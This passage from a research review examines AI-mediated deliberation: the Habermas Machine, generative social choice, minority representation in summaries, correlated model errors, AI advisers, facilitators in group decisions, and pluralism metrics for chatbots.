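7. The members rank the revised versions, then choose between the best of them and the initial statement.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. A statement that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins, and near-copies of a statement don't split its vote. Every ranking has equal weight, but the rule gives minorities no special protection. If three of five members rank a statement for broad expansion first, it wins however much the other two dislike it. Any protection for those two has to come from the drafting or criticism stage.

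Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by forming 75 groups of six and choosing one member of each at random as the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time their group preferred their statement to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the team controlled for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). The mediators were not professionals and the test had no criticism stage, so it shows only that the machine writes better first drafts than trained amateurs.

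Another 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. But they thought the human mediators' statements more often reflected the writer's own opinion.

The criticism stage improved the results. Members chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system drafted some of the statements without using them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms.

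### Division within groups

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% on a policy scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides alters the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

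Agreement did not increase in 75 other groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. These groups also skipped the criticism stage, so the extra reflection that stage prompts could explain part of the difference. But when groups preferred the human mediators' statements to the machine's, their opinions converged about as much, even without a criticism stage. Having a good shared text may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote it.

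The team repeated the procedure with 200 people who were demographically representative of the United Kingdom, in three weekly online sessions. Agreement rose again, and on five of nine issues, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population grew from 60% to 75%, for example, while opinion on Brexit did not change. A politically slanted mediator could also cause such shifts. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side that a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members moved. However, they had only about 125 discussions to compare, so they could have missed a weak link.

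Unlike most citizens' assemblies, these sessions had no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If every member of a panel is wrong about where the traffic will go, the machine can produce a well-written statement that repeats the error.

### The weight of minority views

To see whose opinions shaped the statements, the team used software that places each text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with a policy. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements, rising to 36% after the criticism stage. Members' opinions still moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

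The measure captures a statement's position but not its reasons. A statement could shift toward keeping current access without mentioning deliveries, and the shopkeeper would find little of their own view in it.

These results also come from experiments in which the groups had no power to change policy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2026 essay that builds on the experiments, asks whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. Some might misstate their opinions to pull the text towards their side. The essay warns that the second model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would make their simulated votes less reliable. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), some groups are also considerably less willing to accept AI mediation. If those people stay away, the result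 will not be representative, even if everyone who takes part is treated equally.

Governments have more experience with platforms that select from participants' own statements. Polis, the platform behind the public constitution for an AI model described earlier, has informed national policymaking in Taiwan and elsewhere, and the United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding. These uses don't show how the public would receive an AI-drafted statement.

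### A statement for every large enough group

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, start from the mathematics of elections that fill several seats. The statements are the candidates, and the finished set, called a slate, resembles an elected committee. For *n* people and *k* statements, their process matches each person to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people per statement. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if nobody can find a group of people, another possible statement and a rating *t* such that

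- the group contains at least *n*/*k* people,
- everyone in it would rate the other statement *t* or higher, and
- everyone in it rates their matched statement below *t*.

With 100 people and five statements, *n*/*k* is 20. For any 20 people who share a view, the guarantee only rules out leaving all of them dissatisfied, so a slate can meet it by satisfying just one. Larger groups get more protection because the guarantee applies to any 20 of their members, so at most 19 people who share a view can be left dissatisfied.

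Suppose 100 residents split into camps of 50, 30 and 20 over car-free streets, and each camp has a possible statement that all its members would say captures their view "excellently". The table shows how many members of each camp must be matched to a statement they rate at least that highly.

| Camp | Members | Members the guarantee must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 50 | At least 31 |
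| Expansion with exemptions | 30 | At least 11 |
| Current access | 20 | At least 1 |
| Current access, if one member leaves | 19 | None |

The process usually does better than this minimum. It looks for a statement and a group of 20 people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest. In the example, the broad expansion camp gets two statements, and the other two camps get one each. The fifth statement has to suit the ten people left over from each of the first two camps, so it might propose expansion with exemptions for the first year only.

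Nobody could rate every possible statement, so a language model drafts statements and predicts how each person would rate them. Fish and colleagues proved that the process always meets the guarantee if the model does both tasks perfectly. In their tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time; random guessing would get 50%.

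In August 2024 the team asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion policy and turned the replies into five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

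The guarantee may have contributed little to the high ratings. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the replies and asked it for five representative statements, 78 of the same 100 people rated their matched statement that highly. To check each slate for violations, the team looked for groups whose members all gave the same statement from the other slate at least a certain rating and all rated their matched statement below that level. The largest such group had five people for the team's slate and nine for the simpler one, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. But this check covered only a few of the possible alternatives, so it can't prove that either slate met the guarantee.

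### How model errors weaken the guarantee

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out what happens when the model makes mistakes. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that each group controls a share of the words proportional to its size. With 100 people and 100 words, a group of 20 can claim a 20-word statement.

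Their result depends on four kinds of error:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is how far the ratings of a drafted statement may fall short of the level requested.
- γ is the support a drafted statement gets, as a share of the best possible support.
- μ is the share of the word limit that the model effectively uses.

To have a claim, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and its members' matched statements must all fall more than 2β + δ levels short of what another statement would achieve. Suppose drafted statements get 80% of the best possible support, predictions are off by at most one level, and there are no other errors. A group then needs 25 people to claim 20 words, so the 20 people who want current access lose their guarantee. Even a group of 25 has a claim only if all its matched statements fall more than two levels short.

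Because β depends on the worst prediction, the average error of 0.93 levels is less reassuring than it looks. If a single prediction could be off by three levels, the guarantee would apply only to shortfalls of more than six levels. No shortfall can be that large on a seven-level scale, so the guarantee would protect nobody. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no process can avoid this loss in the worst case, but the results were much better in their simulations with random errors.

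They tested the new process on three sets of drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average rating on all four datasets, from 3.39 to 3.87 on a six-point scale. On the Bowling Green data it scored 3.54, while the alternatives scored between 2.54 and 3.06. But GPT-4o supplied these ratings, and by its judgment, 5% to 19% of the other statements tested revealed a violation of the exact guarantee. The results show that the method can work with ordinary comments, but people would have to rate the slates themselves to show whether they feel represented.

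### One text to act on, or a voice for each group

For the same 100 residents, the Habermas Machine might generate a statement that proposes expanding the car-free streets, allowing deliveries before 10 a.m. and reviewing the effect on shops after a year. A panel could vote on that proposal, and the shopkeeper might accept it as a fair outcome. But someone who read only this statement wouldn't learn that 20 residents wanted to keep current access. They would learn that from the slate, though the city couldn't carry out all five of its statements at once.

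The Habermas Machine thus mainly serves collective decision-making, while generative social choice mainly serves voice. Their headline results, 56% and 84%, measure different things, so they can't show which system is better. Researchers should check whether members accept the Habermas Machine's single text, including those who wanted something else, and whether they still accept it after the city has acted. For generative social choice, they should ask the members of each group whether they recognise their view in the slate. A panel could also use both systems, starting with a slate to see where residents stand before drafting a compromise.

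### Minority opinions in AI summaries

Most organisations that collect thousands of comments will probably summarise them with an ordinary language model, with no voting rule or guarantee. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, then had 4,500 other people each write an opinion and rate a summary on four qualities, including how well it represented their view. They used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary.

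The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the topics, tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and defined minorities in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they used software to find the opinions least like others with the same stance or on the same theme.

| How the study defined a minority | Gap in representation, tariffs | Gap in representation, AI |
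|---|---|---|
| People's own judgment | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual wording or reasoning | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that people used. To check whether the minority groups' smaller size caused the gap, the researchers also split the opinions at random in the same proportions. The gap then fell to between 0.001 and 0.002.

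The two definitions mostly identified different people. One person who felt in the minority said only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which many others also said. Another person, who did not feel in the minority, made the rare argument that tariffs were good for restarting conversations about race. Neither definition identifies people just because they hold an unpopular position. The software looked for unusual reasons within each stance, so a shopkeeper whose complaint about deliveries was typical of their stance would not count as a minority, even if only 20% of residents shared that stance.

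The scores also depend on the trained model, whose ratings correlated moderately with people's (about 0.48, against roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model). The model might give lower scores to vague or unusual opinions even when a summary covers them well, and the random split can't rule this out. The finding is good evidence of a problem worth checking, but the size of the gap will remain uncertain until researchers show the summaries to the people in each minority and ask how well they are represented.

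Larger groups may make the problem worse. The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and combining the statements in two further rounds. This would make each step easier to inspect. But if 5% of residents hold a view and are seated at random, about 60% of the tables will have nobody who holds it, so most statements would omit the view before any were combined.

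### The risk of false consensus

Critics object that a fluent statement can hide a disagreement. Five people might all endorse "a balanced approach that protects local businesses" while disagreeing about whether vans may enter the street. Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise endorsement, which can reward such wording. The follow-up essay acknowledges that larger groups might get short, bland statements with little substance.

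*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Volpe. Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus, so the Habermas Machine, which optimises for consensus, may work against the kind of deliberation that inspired its name.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can include more than one view. It can record that the group agrees on cleaner air but disagrees about deliveries, and people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Outside raters also found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', which makes it unlikely that people preferred them for being vague.

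This reply shows that the system can avoid false consensus, but endorsement ratings can't show whether it did. A simple check would be to ask each member separately what the statement implies in a particular case, such as an 8 a.m. bakery delivery. If their answers differ, they have agreed on the wording but not on a policy.

Another check is the Deliberative Reason Index, which *The Deliberative Deficit* uses to measure meta-consensus, or shared understanding of a dispute. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are, *c*, and how similar their rankings are, *p*. The index is

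1 − 2 × (average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

If two residents have a similarity of 0.8 in both their rankings of the options and their reasons, the index is 1. If they rank the options almost identically (0.9) but for largely unrelated reasons (0.2), it is −0.4. Both pairs might endorse the same statement, but the second pair's agreement might not last if circumstances changed. Comparing the index before and after a session would show whether AI mediation had improved shared understanding or only agreement.

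The danger also depends on how people use the text. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no single collective will exists for a machine to discover, only more or less reasonable representations of it. They compare such texts to compasses, which can guide a group but should not bind it. On this view, the panel should treat the statement as a proposal to amend and vote on. The panel would then have a good chance of noticing a false consensus. If a council instead took the statement as the residents' decision, the residents would have no chance to object.

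A slate hides less disagreement because it keeps conflicting statements separate. But it can still hide differences among the 20 people who share a statement, especially when the last statement has to combine the views of people left over from two camps.

### Whose words the group uses

AI drafting may also replace people's own words. "I've unloaded vans on this street for twenty years" could become "concerns about commercial access", which loses both the speaker's experience and the reason to take the concern seriously. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites research showing that writing with language models makes people's expression more uniform. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine removes much of that side, since members never speak to one another. *Habermolt*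 (2026) goes further, proposing that AI representatives deliberate for people who lack time to keep reading and writing.

Defenders can reply that human mediators and note-takers also replace people's words, and that the Habermas Machine may leave more room for those words than a meeting would. Everyone writes an opinion before seeing any AI text, without pressure from louder members, and can then criticise the draft and vote on it. In surveys, participants usually said they felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure.

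Participants said in 67% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text, and in 60% of cases that their view had not changed. Both must be true in at least 27% of cases, so people fairly often preferred the AI's wording for an opinion they already held. The AI may have expressed their view better than they had, or people may easily accept polished writing as their own. Researchers could test this by showing both texts to other people with the same view and asking which expresses it better.

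Using only participants' own sentences, as Polis does, can exclude statements that would suit the group better. Fish and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of four by drawing from their survey participants, then compared an AI draft for each group with the four members' own statements. They scored each text by the lowest rating any member would give it. The AI draft scored highest 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if all five texts were equally good. GPT-4o predicted these ratings, so the true advantage may be smaller, but it is plausible that a text written for several people suits them better than one person's account.

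Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that keeps this advantage while leaving the final decision to people. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's slate, and the group would adopt the slate only if none of their statements revealed a violation of the guarantee. If 20 residents all said that the shopkeeper's sentence about unloading vans captured their view "excellently", and all rated their matched statements lower, the slate would fail. The organisers could then run the process again or choose a slate that met the guarantee for every statement in the vote.

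## Groups that decide with AI advice

A residents' panel can agree on a well-drafted statement and still be wrong about what car-free streets will do. The city can check some predictions later, such as how many extra cars an hour will use a neighbouring road. On these questions, varied views can make a group more accurate than its individual members, and AI advice can strengthen or weaken that effect.

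### When differences cancel errors

Suppose the true figure turns out to be 100 extra cars an hour, and the panel uses the average of its members' estimates. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The reason is that each person's error has two parts: the error of the group's average, and the person's distance from that average. The distances above and below the average cancel out, which leaves only the first part. The table applies this to three pairs of estimates.

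| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 120 | 105 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 115 and 120 | 117.5 | 312.5 | 6.25 | 306.25 |
| 120 and 150 | 135 | 1,450 | 225 | 1,225 |

In the first pair, one estimate is too low and the other too high, so averaging removes most of the error. In the second, both are too high by similar amounts, and the average is worse than the better of the two estimates. The estimates in the third pair differ as much as those in the first, but both are wrong in the same direction, so their average is far off. Differences between estimates help only when the errors offset each other, and a panel gains nothing from an extreme estimate added only for variety.

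Advice can therefore help every member and still harm the group. Suppose the first pair see a chatbot's forecast of 115, and each person moves halfway towards it, to 102.5 and 117.5. Both forecasts are now closer to the truth, and their average squared error falls from 250 to 156.25. But the variance falls by more, from 225 to 56.25, so the squared error of the panel's average rises from 25 to 100.

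### Models that make the same mistakes

A panel could look for varied views by asking several chatbots. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested how much this helps by giving 18 models news headlines that people had judged in an earlier study. Half of the headlines were genuine. In the rest, researchers had swapped the groups, for example by replacing "men" with "women". Averaging the ratings of eight people raised accuracy from 0.55 for a typical individual to 0.611. Averaging eight models raised it only from 0.61 to 0.652, lower than the 0.721 that GPT-4o scored alone.

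The models gained less because they made similar errors. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with the Q-statistic:

*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

where *a* is the number of headlines that two respondents both judged correctly, *d* is the number they both got wrong, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them got right. A value of 0 means that one respondent's errors reveal nothing about the other's, while values near 1 mean that they mostly fail on the same headlines. The average was 0.387 among people, 0.855 among models and 0.548 in mixed groups.

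Mixed groups did best when they included strong models. Simple averaging gave them an accuracy of 0.678, compared with 0.654 for strong models alone. When a program learned which members to trust on each type of headline, mixed groups reached 0.813. That method needs many past questions with known answers, which a panel facing a single new decision doesn't have. In medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* similarly reports that groups of physicians and models outperformed groups of only physicians or only models on more than 2,000 written cases.

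The overlap between models extends beyond headlines. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so more accurate chatbots may not give more independent advice.

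The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *n* advisers are equally accurate, have no overall tendency to guess high or low, and make errors that have a correlation of ρ between any two of them. Averaging their estimates multiplies the expected squared error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

Five advisers reduce the error to 36% of its original size if the correlation is 0.2, but only to 84% if it is 0.8. At 0.8, adding more advisers cannot bring the error below 80%.

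Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally, which probably explains part of the gap. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on about 14% of questions.

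A panel should therefore be careful about treating agreement between chatbots as confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small exploratory test of four models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it.

### Information or pressure from several advisers

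These studies combined answers by formula, but panel members would read the advice and decide for themselves. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether more AI advisers give people more information or just more pressure to conform. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered alone, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

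The advisers were simple prediction programs that were each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the programs had learned from the same 500 cases. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three advisers were also better than one on the dating task, but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

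The answer the advisers agreed on mattered more than the number of advisers. The table shows how people with three advisers responded on the income task when most of the advisers contradicted their first answer.

| | All three advisers agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Kept their answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so a lone dissenter always took the participant's side in these cases. That support made participants more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong. With five advisers, accuracy still improved when the advice split four to one, but not when it split three to two, which may have left people unsure what to do.

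The evidence for social pressure is weak, although some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. Average ratings of how pushy the advice seemed were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. With several advisers, people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of six comparisons. Unanimous advice was also more accurate, so following it was often sensible. Tsuchiya and Baba also tried giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone with another 88 people, but this made no significant difference to accuracy.

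One way to limit any pressure is to collect people's judgments before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The paper simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

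The advantage came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The second person rejected wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so a panel with a less reliable chatbot might get the opposite result. It also used an extra person in roughly a third of cases, and some of the gain may come from that person rather than from independence.

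### Facts that only one member knows

Group members can also tell one another things, an advantage that averaging can't capture. The shopkeeper knows when the vans arrive, and another resident may know that a nearby school is about to move. Psychologists study how well groups use such knowledge with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds facts that the others lack. Each member's facts make a worse option look best, or at least hide the best one, so the group can reliably find the right answer only if members share what they know.

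In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. If each favourable fact counts as +1 and each unfavourable fact as −1, the best city scored 6 over all the facts and the runner-up scored 2. On each member's own sheet, however, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2, so if the members had voted before the discussion, all five would probably have chosen the runner-up.

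*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) also used a hidden-profile task. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post, each with ten attributes rated average, good or exceptional. All members saw four attributes per candidate, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, but each member's sheet made a different candidate look best.

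In both studies, a language model guided the discussion without knowing the facts or the right answer.

| | Host city | University post |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 (four conditions) | 138 (three conditions) |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o, with a message every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when it judged that a message would help |
| Its methods | Invited people to speak and kept track of pros and cons | Summarised, encouraged quiet members and challenged early agreement |
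| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the AI facilitator | 23% | 56.5% |

The fall from 31% to 23% was not statistically significant, but the facilitator did get people to share more. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts. In 61% of them, every member contributed a new fact, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. If groups with the AI had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city, so most of them brought up enough information but failed to use it.

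Córdova and colleagues tested one facilitator that wrote to the whole group and another that sent private messages to each member. Both led to 26 correct decisions in 46 groups. With the public version, groups mentioned 2.3 of the privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. The private version didn't significantly increase that number, but groups using it spent less time repeating what everyone already knew. Participants liked the public version more.

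The challenges to early agreement may explain why this facilitator succeeded, but the tasks also differed. The groups choosing a candidate knew the exact rule for identifying the best one, while the groups choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much a humid climate mattered. Members in the candidate task also started with different favourites, which gave them a reason to compare what they knew.

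The improvement may also overstate how much better people's judgments became. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the increase could come from a last member joining two who were already right. Comparing the share of individual members who chose correctly with and without a facilitator would show how much of the increase did.

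### Support for a lone dissenter

A member may also stay silent because speaking up is risky. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created this situation with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

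Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Lee and colleagues expected the second version to protect juniors better, because nobody could tell which objections came from a person. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

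| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also restated the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the decision | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Sense of safety in speaking up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with both the discussion and the result. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But when the AI restated their messages, juniors felt less safe and less influential than they did without AI. Interviews suggest they watched the group dismiss their ideas because a machine seemed to have written them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some juniors also disliked the AI's wording or had to wait too long for it to post their point.

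Only 12 juniors used each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The juniors were also defending opinions that the researchers had assigned, so a shopkeeper with a real business at stake might react differently.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across the experiment. The juniors who liked the AI's counterarguments may therefore have felt better about losing without having more influence on the result. That could help a panel's chair, since people who feel the group considered their side may accept defeat more easily. It could also hide a problem if the discussion only looked more open. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups should have listened to the juniors more.

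### People missing from the room

If the panel has no shopkeeper, there may be nobody to raise the worry about deliveries. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool for this problem at a student assembly on university campus sustainability. All 19 delegates were students, and most already cared about the subject. The tool transcribed their small-group discussions and used GPT-4o to invent three people whom the decision might affect, including some with little interest in sustainability. It gave each one a biography, objections to what the students had said, and a question for a panel of experts.

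The invented people were often university maintenance staff or owners of small local businesses. Delegates strongly agreed that the tool had started discussions about missing perspectives. Two groups proposed questions about costs for small businesses that closely resembled the AI's suggestions. But delegates rejected most of the AI's questions, and some delegates found them too general. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly, but they had spent the day in other discussions and there was no control group.

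Nobody asked real business owners or maintenance staff whether the tool represented them well. One delegate warned that it could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The hidden-profile studies suggest another limit. The tool can use an invented shopkeeper to raise a general worry about deliveries, but it can't supply the fact that the bakery's flour arrives at 8 a.m. unless that fact is in the model's training data or the discussion. A tool like this may be most useful early on, when it could help a panel's chair decide whom to invite.

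### Measuring the quality of a decision

Four measures would show whether AI advice with varied viewpoints helps a panel decide well.

| Measure | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The gap between the panel's traffic estimate and the city's later count |
| Unshared facts | The share of facts known to only one member that the panel mentions, and whether its choice fits them |
| Independence of errors | Members' private estimates before and after the advice |
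| Acceptance by the losing side | Whether members who voted against the plan consider the process fair and accept the result |

To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare panels that use AI with similar panels that don't, across many questions, since one panel could be right by luck. They would need about 160 panels in each condition, or 800 people per condition if each panel has five members, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 30% to 45%. On questions of value, researchers can still check whether the panel heard what its members knew and whether the losing side accepts the result.

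Researchers would use the private estimates to detect the problem in the earlier example, where advice improved each member's estimate but made their average worse. They would calculate the average squared error and the variance of the estimates before and after the advice. If the variance falls by more than the average squared error does, the advice has made the group's average less accurate. This could happen even with an excellent overview of the dispute if everyone reads the same one and it contains a mistake.

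If the panel consults several chatbots, researchers should also measure how often the chatbots fail together. Suppose two chatbots are both wrong on 10 questions, giving the same wrong answer on 6 of them, and only one is wrong on another 20. Kim, Garg and colleagues divide the 6 matching errors by the 10 questions that both got wrong, which gives 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by all 30 questions that at least one got wrong, which gives 20%. The second figure is more useful to a panel because it also reflects how often one chatbot could have corrected the other.

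To measure acceptance, researchers should privately ask losing members whether they accept the decision, and compare their answers with those from losing members of panels without AI. They should also record whether the plan changed in response to anything those members proposed. For example, if a shopkeeper on the losing side accepts a plan that was changed to allow the early deliveries they proposed, the shopkeeper had some influence. If acceptance rises but plans never change, the AI may only be making people more comfortable with losing.

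## One question scored by different measures

Each benchmark has its own questions, models and raters, so it is hard to compare their scores. An invented example avoids this problem, because several measures can apply to the same answers. Suppose the dispute over car-free streets grows into one over whether the city should close its whole centre to cars. With the same shares as in Wu and Bodhwani's illustration, 50% of residents are for, 30% are for with exemptions, such as early deliveries, and 20% are against. Three chatbots answer the question:

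- The one-sided chatbot always argues for closure.
- The full chatbot sets out all three views in every reply.
- The sampling chatbot gives one view per reply, and over many replies it gives each view as often as residents hold it.

### Three chatbots and their scores

Coverage is the simplest score if a view counts whenever a reply states it clearly, which is close to the rule that Fu and colleagues used. The one-sided reply covers one view of three, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.5 because half the city holds that view. The full reply scores 1 on both. Every reply from the sampling chatbot covers 0.33, but its weighted coverage is 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 depending on the view, which averages

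0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

A chatbot that matches public opinion perfectly has lower weighted coverage than one that always argues for the largest camp. Other splits of opinion would give the same kind of result, because weighted coverage is the chance that a random resident and a random reply share a view, which can't exceed the largest camp's share.

The ranking reverses for total variation distance, which compares the spread of a chatbot's positions with the survey. The sampling chatbot has a distance of 0 and the one-sided chatbot 0.5. The full chatbot has no score, because it never picks a position. Researchers could give it one, but the score would depend on their method. If they made it choose and it always chose closure, its distance would be 0.5. If they put its replies in a new category, "takes no side", its distance would be 1, the worst possible.

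Stray and colleagues found that people gave approval scores of about 0.75 to an answer for their own side, a little under 0.5 to one for the other side, and nearly 0.7 to a balanced one. The table assumes that residents who are for and against closure would give similar scores, and that both groups would give 0.60 to a reply that argues for exemptions.

| Measure | One-sided | Full | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
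| Coverage of each reply | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Weighted coverage of each reply | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 on average |
| Distance from the survey (0 is a perfect match) | 0.50 | Undefined | 0 |
| Approval from residents for / against (assumed) | 0.75 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.57 on average |
| Maximum equal approval among these replies | No | Yes | Undefined |

Maximum equal approval is undefined for the sampling chatbot because the definition applies to a single answer. Averaging approval over its replies would be misleading. A chatbot that argued for closure half the time and against it the other half would average about 0.62 from each side, a gap of zero, even though every reply was one-sided.

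None of the three chatbots can be tested for steering, because nobody asked them to adopt a viewpoint, or given a Pluralistic Repair Score, because nobody pushed back on their replies. Felt representation is unknown until members of each camp rate the replies.

### Conflicts between the measures

The full chatbot does best in most rows, but its advantage depends partly on answer length. Stray and colleagues point out that an answer's OvertonScore always improves as it includes more perspectives, but longer answers are harder to read. If the city had ten camps, a 150-word reply could give each only 15 words. Researchers can show this tradeoff by reporting coverage at fixed lengths, such as 150 and 300 words.

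Equal approval can conflict with covering minority views. Suppose the full chatbot drops its paragraph on exemptions, and approval rises slightly to 0.70 among both residents for closure and residents against it. The chatbot now has maximum equal approval, although its coverage has fallen to 0.67 and its weighted coverage to 0.7. Equal approval is measured only among residents for and against closure, so it protects the 20% who are against closure but not the 30% who want exemptions.

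Stray and colleagues mention that some people may prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. In this example, residents who support closure outnumber opponents by 2.5 to 1. The one-sided reply gets 1.56 times as much approval from the larger side as from the smaller, while the full reply gets equal approval from both. The one-sided reply would therefore score better under a proportional rule, because its ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

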